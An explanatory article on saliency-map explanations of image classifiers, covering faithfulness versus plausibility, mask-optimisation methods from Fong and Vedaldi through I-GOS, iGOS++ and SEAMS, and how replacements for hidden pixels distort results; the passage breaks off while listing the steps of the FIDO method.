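# Faithfulness and generalisation of saliency-map explanations of image classifiers

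## What a saliency map claims about a classifier

A saliency map is an image-sized array of scores that indicate how much each pixel or region of a picture mattered to an image classifier's output. People usually view it as a heatmap over the picture, bright where the scores are high. Saliency maps have been used on deep neural networks since about 2013, and in medical imaging they have become a common way to check what a diagnostic model responds to.

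An image classifier is a function, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns one number for each label on a fixed list. ImageNet, the dataset behind most of the experiments in this field, has 1,000 labels, "ladybug" and "wash basin" among them. The number for label $c$ is its score $S_c$, which can take any value. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

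$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. The denominator of each probability depends on every label's score, so the probability of "cat" can rise because the cat score went up or because other labels' scores went down. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores for this reason when generating images typical of a class. For the same reason, a saliency map for a label's score can differ from one for its probability.

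The same paper proposed the gradient map. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to every pixel, and the map records the size of that derivative. A small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) pointed out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that if the classifier is linear, $f(x) = \langle w, x \rangle + b$, the gradient is always $w$, so every image gets the same map regardless of its content.

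Class-activation maps come from inside the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids, and each grid $f_k$ records where in the image one visual pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that sum each grid over all positions and then take a weighted sum of the results, so that the map

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

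adds up, cell by cell, to exactly the score $S_c$. Their grids measured 13 or 14 cells a side in the networks they modified, and they stretched the map to the size of the image afterwards. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extended the idea to networks without that particular final layer, with averaged gradients in place of the weights $w_k^c$.

An optimised mask is an array of values from 0 to 1 that sets how much of each pixel to keep. A replacement such as grey, blur or noise fills in the rest. An algorithm adjusts the mask until the classifier gives the desired output on the masked image.

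The three kinds of map therefore make different claims, about the effect of tiny changes to pixels, the make-up of a sum in a late layer, and the effect of hiding part of the picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. Their smallest example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. One standard method compares the input with a reference input and divides the difference in output among the features. It correctly credits each feature with one half when the reference is $(0,0)$, and the second feature with the whole difference when the reference is $(1,0)$.

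### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) describes a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class whose pictures contain snow. A classifier could reach 100% accuracy on that class by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. If one saliency map for a correct prediction by this classifier neatly outlined the bear and another highlighted the snow, the second would be the better explanation because it shows what the classifier used, although most people would pick the first.

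An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, as the bear map does, and faithful if it matches what the classifier uses, as the snow map does. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction for language systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it.

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately built a classifier of this kind. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 hand-picked photographs, with snow behind every wolf and behind no husky. On 60 further images, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. They then showed people ten of its predictions, including two mistakes due to its reliance on snow. Before seeing explanations of the predictions,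 more than a third of the participants trusted the model, and a little under half mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Trust dropped substantially after they saw the explanations, though the sample was small.

Ordinary classifiers show a milder form of the same thing. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut the object out of 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the hole with generated background, and tested a range of current models. Six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. Showing the object on a neutral background instead lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points. These networks rely mainly on the object but also use its surroundings. A faithful map of one of their predictions might therefore have to mark some of both, and nobody can tell the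 right proportions by looking at the picture.

Agreement with a human-drawn outline is weak evidence of faithfulness, because annotators can mark where the object is but not which evidence the network relied on. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the same point about box and outline annotations in general. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared saliency methods on breast MRI scans. Most of the methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but they differed considerably when the researchers removed the highlighted patches and measured the effect on the model. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, which does not excuse a bad map. Faithfulness is relative to the trained model, however well it performs, so a faithful map of a poor classifier should often look poor.

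A map can also look absurd and still be accurate. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a small network on images of cats and cars, with a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top-left corner of every car image. Test accuracy is 98.0% when the car images have the square and 63.0% when they don't. On images without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaks in that corner 92% of the time. The corner is empty in those images, but for this network the missing square is probably evidence against "car".

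### An explanation as a rule that predicts

"Matches what the classifier actually uses" is still loose. Fong and Vedaldi offered a definition that one can compute with. For Fong and Vedaldi an explanation is a rule that predicts the response of a classifier $f$ to certain inputs. Their first example concerns a robin detector with outputs $+1$ and $-1$:

$$Q(x; f):\quad f(x) = +1 \;\text{ exactly when }\; x \in A_{\text{robin}}$$

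where $A_{\text{robin}}$ stands for all pictures of robins. In words, the detector answers "robin" exactly when the picture shows a robin. No real detector is perfect, so the rule holds only approximately, and its faithfulness is its expected prediction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\left[\, 1 - \delta_{Q(x;f)} \,\right]$$

Here $\delta_Q$ equals 1 when the rule holds for the image $x$ and 0 when it fails, and $p(x)$ is a distribution over images. $\mathcal{L}$ is the share of images on which the rule incorrectly describes the classifier, so a lower value means a more faithful explanation.

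A rule's error can change with the range of pictures over which it has to predict, even when the classifier stays the same. In the polar bear example, let $f$ be the snow detector. One rule says that $f$ answers "polar bear" exactly when there is a bear, and another says that it does so exactly when there is snow. In the original dataset every bear stands on snow and no other picture has any, so both rules have an error of zero. If we instead draw equally from four kinds of picture (bears on snow, bears on grass, snow without a bear, and grass without a bear), the bear rule fails on the second and third kinds. Its error rises to one half, while the snow rule's error stays at zero.

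Generalisation is thus part of what faithfulness means under this definition. Shrink $p(x)$ to a single picture and any rule that records the classifier's answer on it scores perfectly, including the useless rule that $f$ says "polar bear" for this exact file. A rule that fits only the input it was made from predicts nothing else. Fong and Vedaldi therefore treat the search for explanations as an ordinary learning problem,

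$$\text{choose } Q \text{ to minimise}\quad \operatorname{error}_n(Q) + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{complexity}(Q)$$

in which the first term is the rule's average error on $n$ sample images and the second, the regulariser, penalises complicated rules, with the number $\lambda$ setting how heavily. They give the regulariser two jobs, to keep the rule simple enough to read and to make it hold beyond the $n$ samples.

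A saliency map is a much narrower rule than the one about robins. It is a local explanation, which predicts $f$ only near one image $x_0$, and for a mask "near" means copies of $x_0$ with parts deleted. The rule might be that hiding a particular region makes the score for "robin" collapse. It should still hold when the mask changes slightly. Fong and Vedaldi tested this by blurring their masks, cutting them to hard-edged shapes and using them to edit 5,000 ImageNet images with flat colour, noise and blur. The scores still fell quickly. This is evidence that the rules extend to other edits of the same image, but not that they extend to other images. Dabkowski and Gal argued that masks optimised one image at a time overfit the image and miss the general behaviour of the classifier.

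*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) still uses the predictive view, applying it to language models, and counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. One limit of this view is that expected error is an average. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) finds that an explanation can be accurate on average over a neighbourhood but wrong on the part of it that the explanation picks out, which is where a reader will apply it. Another limit is that the definition leaves several choices open. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) splits any measure of faithfulness into the inputs it compares, the response it counts as favourable, and how it combines the results. Changing any of these can change the same map's score.

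The definition also concerns only behaviour. Fong and Vedaldi distinguish what a classifier has learned to do from how it does it, and concentrate on the former. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and reserves explanatory faithfulness for a step-by-step match with the internal mechanism. A rule about snow can match the classifier's outputs perfectly without identifying which layers detect the snow. For saliency maps, the relevant standard is behavioural faithfulness, which is already demanding.

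### Sufficient and destroying regions

"The part that mattered" has two natural definitions, both based on hiding parts of the image. A region is sufficient if replacing everything else preserves the prediction, and destroying if replacing only that region removes the prediction. Dabkowski and Gal look for the smallest region of each kind. In their example, a photograph of several seals, the smallest sufficient region is a scrap of one face with some whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier labels it "seal" with over 90% confidence. The smallest destroying region is far larger, because it has to cover the evidence for every seal.

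A toy classifier shows why the two differ. Its input has three patches, A, B and C, which add $+2$, $+2$ and $-1$ to the score for "cat". A hidden patch adds 0, and the classifier outputs "cat" when the total is positive. To compute probabilities, suppose the only other label has a fixed score of 0.

| Visible patches | Total | Probability of "cat" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 | 0.95 | cat |
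| A and B | 4 | 0.98 | cat |
| A and C, or B and C | 1 | 0.73 | cat |
| A alone, or B alone | 2 | 0.88 | cat |
| C alone | −1 | 0.27 | not cat |
| none | 0 | 0.50 | not cat |

Either patch A or patch B alone is enough to preserve the prediction, so hiding only one of them does not destroy it. The smallest sufficient region is therefore one patch, while the smallest region that must be hidden to destroy the prediction is two patches. A mask that keeps only A correctly identifies a smallest sufficient region, even though the classifier added up A, B and C on the original image.

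Real networks can also have pixels that, like patch C, lower the confidence in a label. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, looked for pixel sets that are both sufficient and destroying. For a picture that a standard network labelled "wash basin" with confidence 0.6, such a set scored about 0.76 by itself, and certain further pixels brought the confidence back down to 0.6, much as C lowers the toy's confidence from 0.98 to 0.95. On average, their method needed only about 4% of the image to keep the label, but about 53% to reproduce the original confidence as well. The share of a picture that counts as important therefore depends heavily on whether an explanation has to reproduce the confidence or only the label.

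Adding pixels can even flip the label. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels sufficient for "ladybug" where adding at most 20 more from the same photograph changed the label to "newt", although the classifier labels the whole photograph "ladybug". The same happens in the toy example if C contributes $-3$ instead of $-1$. A alone then gives 2 and "cat", A with C gives $-1$ and "not cat", and all three patches give 1 and "cat". Hiding either $+2$ patch from the whole image now changes the label to "not cat", though A alone is still sufficient for "cat". So we cannot predict from a region's sufficiency alone what the classifier will do when more of the picture is visible.

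Hiding a patch of a real image also doesn't reduce its contribution to exactly zero, as it does in the toy example. An optimised mask that produces the wanted output leaves two questions open. The first is whether the mask shows what the classifier used on this image, or only one edit that happens to produce that output. If it does show what the classifier used, such as the snow under one particular polar bear, the second question is whether the finding holds for other images of polar bears.

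## How a mask is optimised against the prediction

Optimising a mask is an iterative process that needs a trained classifier with fixed weights, a picture $x$, a label $c$ and a replacement $r$, such as a blurred copy of the picture.

1. Start with some mask $m$.
2. Form the masked image $\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot r$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.
3. Run the classifier on $\tilde{x}$ and read off $f_c(\tilde{x})$, usually the label's probability or score.
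4. Compute the loss, a single number that is low when the output is the wanted one and the mask is small and smooth.
5. Run a backward pass, which gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every mask value. Move each value a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Go back to step 2, until the loss stops falling or the steps run out.

Repeating step 5 is gradient descent. Fong and Vedaldi describe their mask as accumulating the same kind of information as the gradient map over several backward passes, each on a differently masked picture.

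### The preservation and deletion objectives

The loss in step 4 comes in two basic versions, one for each kind of region. Preservation looks for a small sufficient region and deletion for a small destroying region:

$$\text{preservation:}\quad \min_m\; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\tilde{x})$$

$$\text{deletion:}\quad \min_m\; \lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + f_c(\tilde{x})$$

The term $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of all mask values, so it measures how much of the picture the mask keeps, while $\lVert 1-m \rVert_1$ measures how much it hides. $\lambda$ sets the penalty per pixel. Without this penalty, keeping the whole picture would usually solve the first problem well enough, and hiding all of it would usually do the same for the second.

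The toy classifier with three patches ($+2$, $+2$ and $-1$ for "cat") is small enough to work through by hand, if we let a half-hidden patch add half its amount. Here is preservation with $\lambda = 0.21$, starting from the full picture and moving each mask value by exactly its derivative:

| | A | B | C | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.32 |
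| After one step | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.94 | −0.42 |
| End | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.88 | −0.67 |

C shrinks fastest because keeping it adds to the size penalty and also lowers the score. The final mask keeps half of A and half of B. But a mask that keeps all of A and none of B has the same size, probability and loss, and descent would have stayed at that mask if it had started there. The first mask's heatmap would show two patches of equal, moderate importance, while the second's would show a single decisive patch. This difference would come only from the starting mask, since the classifier and the objective are the same.

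### Smoothness, jitter and a coarse grid

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 mask values. With that much freedom, descent tends to find artefacts, such as sharp edges drawn by the mask itself, and smooth masks have less room for them. Fong and Vedaldi therefore extended the deletion objective:

$$\min_m\; \lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[ f_c(\tilde{x}_\tau) \big]$$

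The middle term is the total-variation penalty. It raises the difference between the mask value at each position $u$ and each neighbour's value to the power $\beta$, then sums the results. If a mask completely hides a 10-by-10 block of grid cells, only the 40 cell edges on the block's border contribute, and the sum is 40. If it hides 100 scattered cells, no two of them touching, each contributes 4 and the sum is 400. Fong and Vedaldi set $\beta = 3$, which also favours soft borders, because a jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while the same rise in four equal steps adds only $4 \times (1/4)^3 = 1/16$.

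In the last term, $\tilde{x}_\tau$ is the masked image when the picture and mask are offset by a small random shift $\tau$, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over these shifts. Fong and Vedaldi drew shifts of 0 to 3 pixels. A mask that works only when it lines up with particular pixels does badly on this average.

They also optimised a grid of 28 by 28 values (784 in total), enlarged it eightfold to the size of the picture, and smoothed it with a Gaussian blur 5 pixels wide. They ran 300 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1, $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$. As the formula stands, hiding a tenth of the grid adds only about 0.008 to the loss, so it is worthwhile whenever it lowers the probability by more than that (leaving smoothness aside).

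The starting mask was the smallest disc in the centre of the picture that, when blurred, caused 99% of the drop in probability caused by blurring the whole picture. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so some of the agreement between these masks and the object may come from the mask's starting position.

The results could still be surprising. For one picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon and not the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the label's probability more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi looked through ImageNet's pictures for that label, which seemed to show more spoons than jars. On a picture of a truck, a rival method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Both tests measured how an edit changed the prediction, which a gradient map or class-activation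 map doesn't do by itself.

### Fixing the area

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ have no natural values. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected that the classifier's response, the mask's area and its smoothness are not in comparable units. Different weights give different masks, and nothing says which of them is the better explanation. They replaced the size penalty with a fixed area. For a chosen fraction $a$ of the $N$ pixels, the mask is

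$$m_a = \arg\max_m\; f_c(\tilde{x}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert m \rVert_1 = aN,\;\; m \text{ smooth}$$

An extremal perturbation is the mask with the smallest area for which the classifier's response reaches a set level. By default, that level is the classifier's score on the original image.

Gradient descent can't easily enforce an exact constraint, so the method sorts the mask values and penalises their squared distance from the ideal sorted list of $(1-a)N$ zeros followed by $aN$ ones. With ten pixels and $a = 0.2$, a mask with 0.2 everywhere has the right total but a penalty of 1.6, and only a mask with two ones and eight zeros has no penalty. The penalty therefore also discourages the half-kept patches of the toy example. It reintroduces a weight, but Fong and colleagues make that weight as large as the arithmetic allows, starting at 300 and doubling it twice during the run,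 and beyond a certain point it hardly affects the resulting mask.

Smoothness comes from how they build the mask. They optimise a coarse auxiliary mask $\bar{m}$ and compute the real one from it:

$$m(u) = \max_v\; k(u-v)\,\bar{m}(v)$$

where the kernel $k$ is a disc that is flat in the middle and fades at the edge. Ordinary smoothing takes an average, so a single 1 among zeros ends up as a faint smudge. Taking the maximum leaves the 1 at full strength and surrounds it with a soft disc, and the mask can never change faster from pixel to pixel than the kernel does. In practice a softened maximum replaces the strict one, because the strict one passes a derivative back to only one value at a time.

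They optimised a separate mask for each area of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the picture, taking 1,600 steps each time and starting from a mask that keeps everything. Viewed from smallest to largest, the masks show what the network's score depends on most. At 5% the mask might keep a banjo's fretboard or an elephant's tusk, and by 20% it covers more of the object. The score rose steadily with the area for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images, which Fong and colleagues took as a sign that the network mostly accumulates evidence as more of the picture becomes visible.

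That figure is weaker support than it looks. The optimiser chooses which pixels to add at each larger area, so the score can fall only if nearly every possible addition lowers it. The check also covered only areas below the one at which the mask reaches the original score. Above that area the score can fall, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A mask that keeps about 15% of a picture of a porcupine scores higher than the whole picture.

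They used the score before the softmax, so the gain can't come from lower scores for rival labels. Either the hidden 85% contained pixels that count against "porcupine", like patch C in the toy example, or the blurred surroundings and the outline of the mask raised the score. We can't tell which from the score alone. At about 20% of the area, blurring just the selected region lowers the score about as far as blurring everything, which is good evidence that the region matters. But the region doesn't account for the original score. If the hidden pixels pulled that score down, a faithful explanation would have to include them, but an objective that rewards the highest possible score favours masks that leave them out.

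### Integrated gradients in I-GOS and iGOS++

The area constraint changes which mask is best, but gradient descent may not find that mask because it uses only information about small changes. It can stop at a mask that is better than all its neighbours but much worse than some mask further away. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) gives examples from Fong and Vedaldi's method, including a mask for "impala" that settled on the grass.

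The toy classifier has the same problem under the deletion objective with $\lambda = 0.1$. With everything visible, the probability of "cat" is 0.95 and barely changes with small edits. Its derivative with respect to A's mask value is 0.09, which is less than the 0.10 penalty for hiding A, and the same is true for B. So descent hides nothing and stops at a loss of 0.95, although hiding A and B completely would reduce the loss to 0.47.

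I-GOS, the method of Qi and his co-authors, makes use of the fact that we know roughly where the classifier's output is lowest, namely at the fully hidden picture. It averages the derivative over a series of fainter masks on the way there:

$$\nabla^{IG} f_c(m) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial}{\partial m}\, f_c\!\left(\tilde{x}\big(\tfrac{s}{S}\, m\big)\right)$$

where $\tilde{x}(\tfrac{s}{S} m)$ is the picture under the mask $m$ scaled down by $s/S$, and $S$ is usually 20. This average is the integrated gradient. In the toy example it comes to 0.11 for A and for B, just above the price of hiding them, so the mask starts to hide both and keeps going until they are gone. The size and smoothness penalties keep their ordinary derivatives.

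Since every integrated gradient takes many passes through the network, I-GOS starts with a long step and shortens it until the loss falls enough. It needs 10 to 20 steps, while the older method takes hundreds. On ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, Qi and colleagues measured about 6 seconds per picture on the 28-by-28 grid, compared with 15 for the older method. In a test on another network, I-GOS reached a lower final loss at all three penalty settings they tried, for example 0.22 compared with 0.33. They can't prove that it converges, and it still stops at local optima in some cases.

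A mask with a lower loss is not always a better explanation. In one I-GOS experiment, masks were judged by the deletion score, where lower is better, and the insertion score, where higher is better. Removing the total-variation penalty at full resolution improved the deletion score slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, but cut the insertion score from 0.52 to 0.37. The less restricted mask was slightly better at lowering the predicted probability but much worse at marking pixels that could support the prediction. In a picture of a daddy longlegs, I-GOS covered the entire legs only when random noise was added to the picture during optimisation, perhaps because without noise, breaking each leg somewhere was already enough to lower the probability.

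*iGOS++* (2020) addresses this by optimising the region both to destroy the prediction when hidden and to support it when shown alone. In the toy example, adding patch B to a region that contains only A raises the probability for the region alone only from 0.88 to 0.98, but lowers the probability for the rest of the picture from 0.73 to 0.27. The combined objective therefore strongly favours including both patches. According to a retrospective by the same group, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the change raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% at high resolutions.

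iGOS++ also alters the total-variation penalty so that a change in the mask costs little where the picture's colours change and a lot where they are uniform. This suppresses scattered specks, but it also pulls the mask's border towards the edges of objects whatever the classifier uses. A mask that neatly follows an outline owes some of that neatness to the penalty, and I wouldn't count it towards faithfulness.

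Current methods still combine the preservation and deletion objectives. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) adds them in one loss and penalises the square of the average mask value, so each further pixel increases the penalty by more as the mask grows. It also replaces the coarse grid with a weight at each position that spreads to its neighbours through a bell curve. The optimiser sets the curve's width separately for each position. The loss favours wide curves but allows narrow ones where a sharp border helps.

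### SEAMS

The most recent method in this line is SEAMS, from July 2026. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, return to preservation alone, with a full-resolution mask and no total-variation penalty. The optimiser adjusts one unrestricted number $\ell$ per pixel, and three operations turn these numbers into a mask:

$$u = \ln(1 + e^{\ell}), \qquad \bar{u} = \alpha\,\frac{u}{\operatorname{mean}(u)}, \qquad M = \operatorname{clip}(\bar{u}, 0, 1)$$

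The first step, the softplus, makes every value positive. The second rescales the values so that their average is $\alpha$, the budget. The third clips anything above 1 to 1. For example, if four pixels have $u = (9, 1, 1, 1)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, their mean is 3, so rescaling gives $(1.5, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17)$ and clipping gives $(1, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17)$. Raising one pixel's value lowers the others' share, which drives most of the mask close to 0 or 1 without the sorting that extremal perturbations need. The budget is an upper limit on the area because clipping discards the excess, so the mask in this example keeps an average of 0.375 of the picture instead of 0.5.

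The optimiser learns the budget together with the mask, starting from 0.25. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\ell, \alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\Big[\big\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x})) - g(x) \big\rVert^2\Big] + \lambda_\alpha\, \alpha$$

Here $g$ is the output the user wants to preserve, and $g(x)$ is its value on the original picture, computed once. $\mathcal{A}$ is a random crop, rotation, flip, blur or change of colour applied to the masked picture, and it serves a similar purpose to Fong and Vedaldi's jitter. The replacement is a mixture of a strong blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same picture. Each picture takes 2,000 steps and about 40 seconds. Trained maskers, such as Dabkowski and Gal's, produce a mask in one pass, but Sarpong and Commey note that this adds a second model whose validity also needs checking.

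Unlike the earlier objectives, the squared distance penalises an output above the original as well as one below it, so the loss does not reward a mask for raising the porcupine score above its original value. The second term, however, brings back the trade-off that extremal perturbations were meant to remove. Trędowicz and colleagues use $\lambda_\alpha = 2$ throughout. For a class probability, a budget of 0.017 then adds 0.034 to the loss, as much as an error of about 0.18 in the probability. The same weight applies when $g$ is a list of several hundred numbers, where an error of a given size means something quite different.

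They tried three choices of $g$, two of which concern the inside of the network. ViT-S/16 is a vision transformer that cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each square (the patch tokens) and one for the whole image (the embedding). The budgets below are averages over ten images, and the scores come from a random sample of ImageNet's validation images.

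| Output preserved (ViT-S/16) | Final budget | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.017 | 0.822 | 0.257 |
| Whole-image embedding | 0.086 | 0.814 | 0.267 |
| Patch tokens | 0.063 | 0.789 | 0.284 |

The mask depends on which output it is optimised against. For one picture of a sundae, the network gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for "ice cream" kept part of the white scoop, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" kept part of the brown drizzle. The mask for the embedding covered both, with a budget more than six times as large. A description of what the model used therefore has to specify the output.

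The deletion scores in the table look worse than those of I-GOS, but the networks and the replacements for removed pixels differ. In a direct comparison on a larger transformer, Trędowicz and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first and filled the gaps by interpolation. The average probability over the whole removal was 27% for iGOS++ and 40% for SEAMS, so iGOS++ had found the more damaging pixels. SEAMS, which optimises only for preservation, did better when they kept only the top 10% of pixels, retaining 74% of the probability compared with 43% for iGOS++.

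Five runs with different random seeds produced similar masks, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. For the class probability on ViT-S/16, two masks overlapped on average in 62% of the area they covered together. If the masks are of equal size, roughly a quarter of the pixels in each are missing from the other. The published algorithm starts every $\ell$ at zero, so the seeds vary the random distortions but not the starting mask. The agreement between runs therefore doesn't rule out that the final mask depends on the starting mask, as it does in the toy example.

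Between ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network of similar size, the overlap fell to about 12% and the correlation to around 0.3. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two architectures rely on different visual evidence, but their follow-up test makes me doubt that. With only 10% of the pixels kept, masks made for the transformer retained a probability of 59% on the transformer and 54% on the convolutional network. Randomly scattered pixels retained 44% on the convolutional network, because interpolation can rebuild much of a picture from an even scatter. If each network can also use the region found for the other, the low overlap could simply mean that a picture contains several sufficient regions and that the optimiser finds a different one for each network.

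### What a successful run proves

When a run succeeds, anyone can verify the classifier's output by putting the masked image through it again. The region may not be the smallest that produces this output, because the optimiser may have stopped early. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that, on a coarse grid of 7 by 7 patches, a systematic search found small sufficient regions more reliably than I-GOS did.

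It also does not show that the classifier relied on the region in the original picture, though it can suggest where to look. The same group applied iGOS++ to a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and some of the masks fell on a printed character in the corner of the image. In a separate check, they found that for some patients the character alone was enough for the network to make the diagnosis. Removing such characters from the data made the classifiers generalise much better. Trędowicz and colleagues note that their own masks are sufficient only together with the material that fills the rest of the picture.

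## What replaces the hidden pixels

An image classifier takes an array of fixed size, so a mask can't remove pixels from a picture. It can't leave them empty either, because a convolutional network slides small filters across every position, and each position must hold a value. Hiding a pixel therefore means giving it another value, and the classifier responds to that value as it would to any other.

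The toy classifier avoided this problem because a hidden patch added 0 to the score for "cat". Suppose that the replacement itself counts for or against "cat":

| Each hidden patch adds | Smallest sufficient region | Smallest destroying region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A alone, or B alone | A and B |
| −1 | A and B | A alone, or B alone |
| +1 | no patch at all | none exists |

All three rows use the same classifier and picture. If the replacement counts against "cat", one visible patch is no longer enough to keep the prediction, and hiding one patch is enough to change it. If the replacement counts in favour of "cat", the classifier predicts "cat" even when the whole picture is hidden. A mask therefore shows how the classifier responds when a region is replaced with grey, blur or noise, which can differ from how it would respond without the region's evidence.

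### Colour, noise and blur

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 by 16 pixel squares in ImageNet pictures and tested ResNet-50 on them. With random squares missing, the network labelled a picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle". When they blacked out half of every picture, the predictions were concentrated on a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network's answers also changed quickly when they removed the least important squares first, so lost evidence can't be the main cause. They call this distortion missingness bias, and also found it with other replacements for the missing pixels.

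Replacements also differ in how much evidence they erase. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, cut the bird out of 1,000 pictures and filled the hole in four ways. A standard network recognised 92.3% of the original birds. The last column gives the share it still got right after each replacement.

| Replacement | What can survive | What it can add | Still correct |
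|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | colours, large shapes, outline | a smooth patch in a sharp picture | 26.4% |
| Grey | outline | a flat area with hard edges | 13.3% |
| Generated background | whatever the generator infers from the surroundings | the generator's guesses | 8.9% |
| Noise | outline | fine texture over the whole region | 4.4% |
| Patch from another image | outline | genuine evidence for other labels | not tested |

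A low score can mean that the evidence is gone or that the replacement has added evidence for something else, so the last column doesn't rank the replacements from worst to best. Noise and generated background both overwrite every pixel of the bird, so noise can't have scored lower by erasing more of them. It probably pushed the classifier towards other labels, while the generated background left a normal habitat from which the network could sometimes guess the species.

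Blur has the opposite weakness, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes fine detail but hardly changes anything that varies gradually. Dabkowski and Gal point to seashores and mountains, which look much the same after blurring. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole pictures with the radius that Fong and Vedaldi's method uses, and the classifier still gave the correct label an average probability of 0.32, far above chance. When the classifier still recognises a completely blurred picture, the optimiser cannot find a valid deletion mask. It can lower the probability only by exploiting something other than the lost detail, such as the borders between sharp and blurred areas.

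A flat colour erases more but is never neutral. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of green, which might suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". Filling each segment of the picture with its own average colour hides little. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared this with using six fixed colours and random ones, all of which hid more from the classifier. The average colour did worse as the segments got finer, because many small uniform pieces form a mosaic of the original.

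Covering the hidden pixels with a patch from another photograph gives the region natural texture and leaves little of the original content. But if the patch shows a dog's ear, it is evidence for "dog", and a fall in the probability of "cat" may come from the ear rather than from hiding the original pixels. Averaging over patches from many photographs would reduce the influence of any one patch, but not the effect of the seams around the region.

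One way to limit the damage is to stop the mask from relying on any single replacement. Dabkowski and Gal used a strong blur half the time and a random colour with added noise the other half, and report much better masks. SEAMS takes a similar approach, mixing blur with a distorted copy. Another way is to get the classifier used to the replacement. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, fill hidden areas with random noise that has the same mean and spread as the picture, and train the classifier jointly with the network that makes the masks, using both masked and unmasked pictures. The masks then explain this new classifier, so the approach can't help someone understand a model that is already in use.

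### Content from a generative model

All of these replacements ignore the rest of the picture. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, asked instead what the classifier would answer, on average, over everything that could plausibly have been in the hidden region:

$$P(c \mid x_{\text{visible}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{hidden}} \sim p(x_{\text{hidden}} \mid x_{\text{visible}})}\big[\, P_c(x_{\text{visible}}, x_{\text{hidden}}) \,\big]$$

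Nobody knows the true distribution $p$ of hidden content, so a generative model $G$, a network trained to complete pictures with holes, stands in for it. Their method is called FIDO. It gives each pixel $u$ a probability $\theta_u$ of staying visible, starting at 0.5, and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of masks by tossing a weighted coin for every pixel, so that each mask value is exactly 0 or 1.
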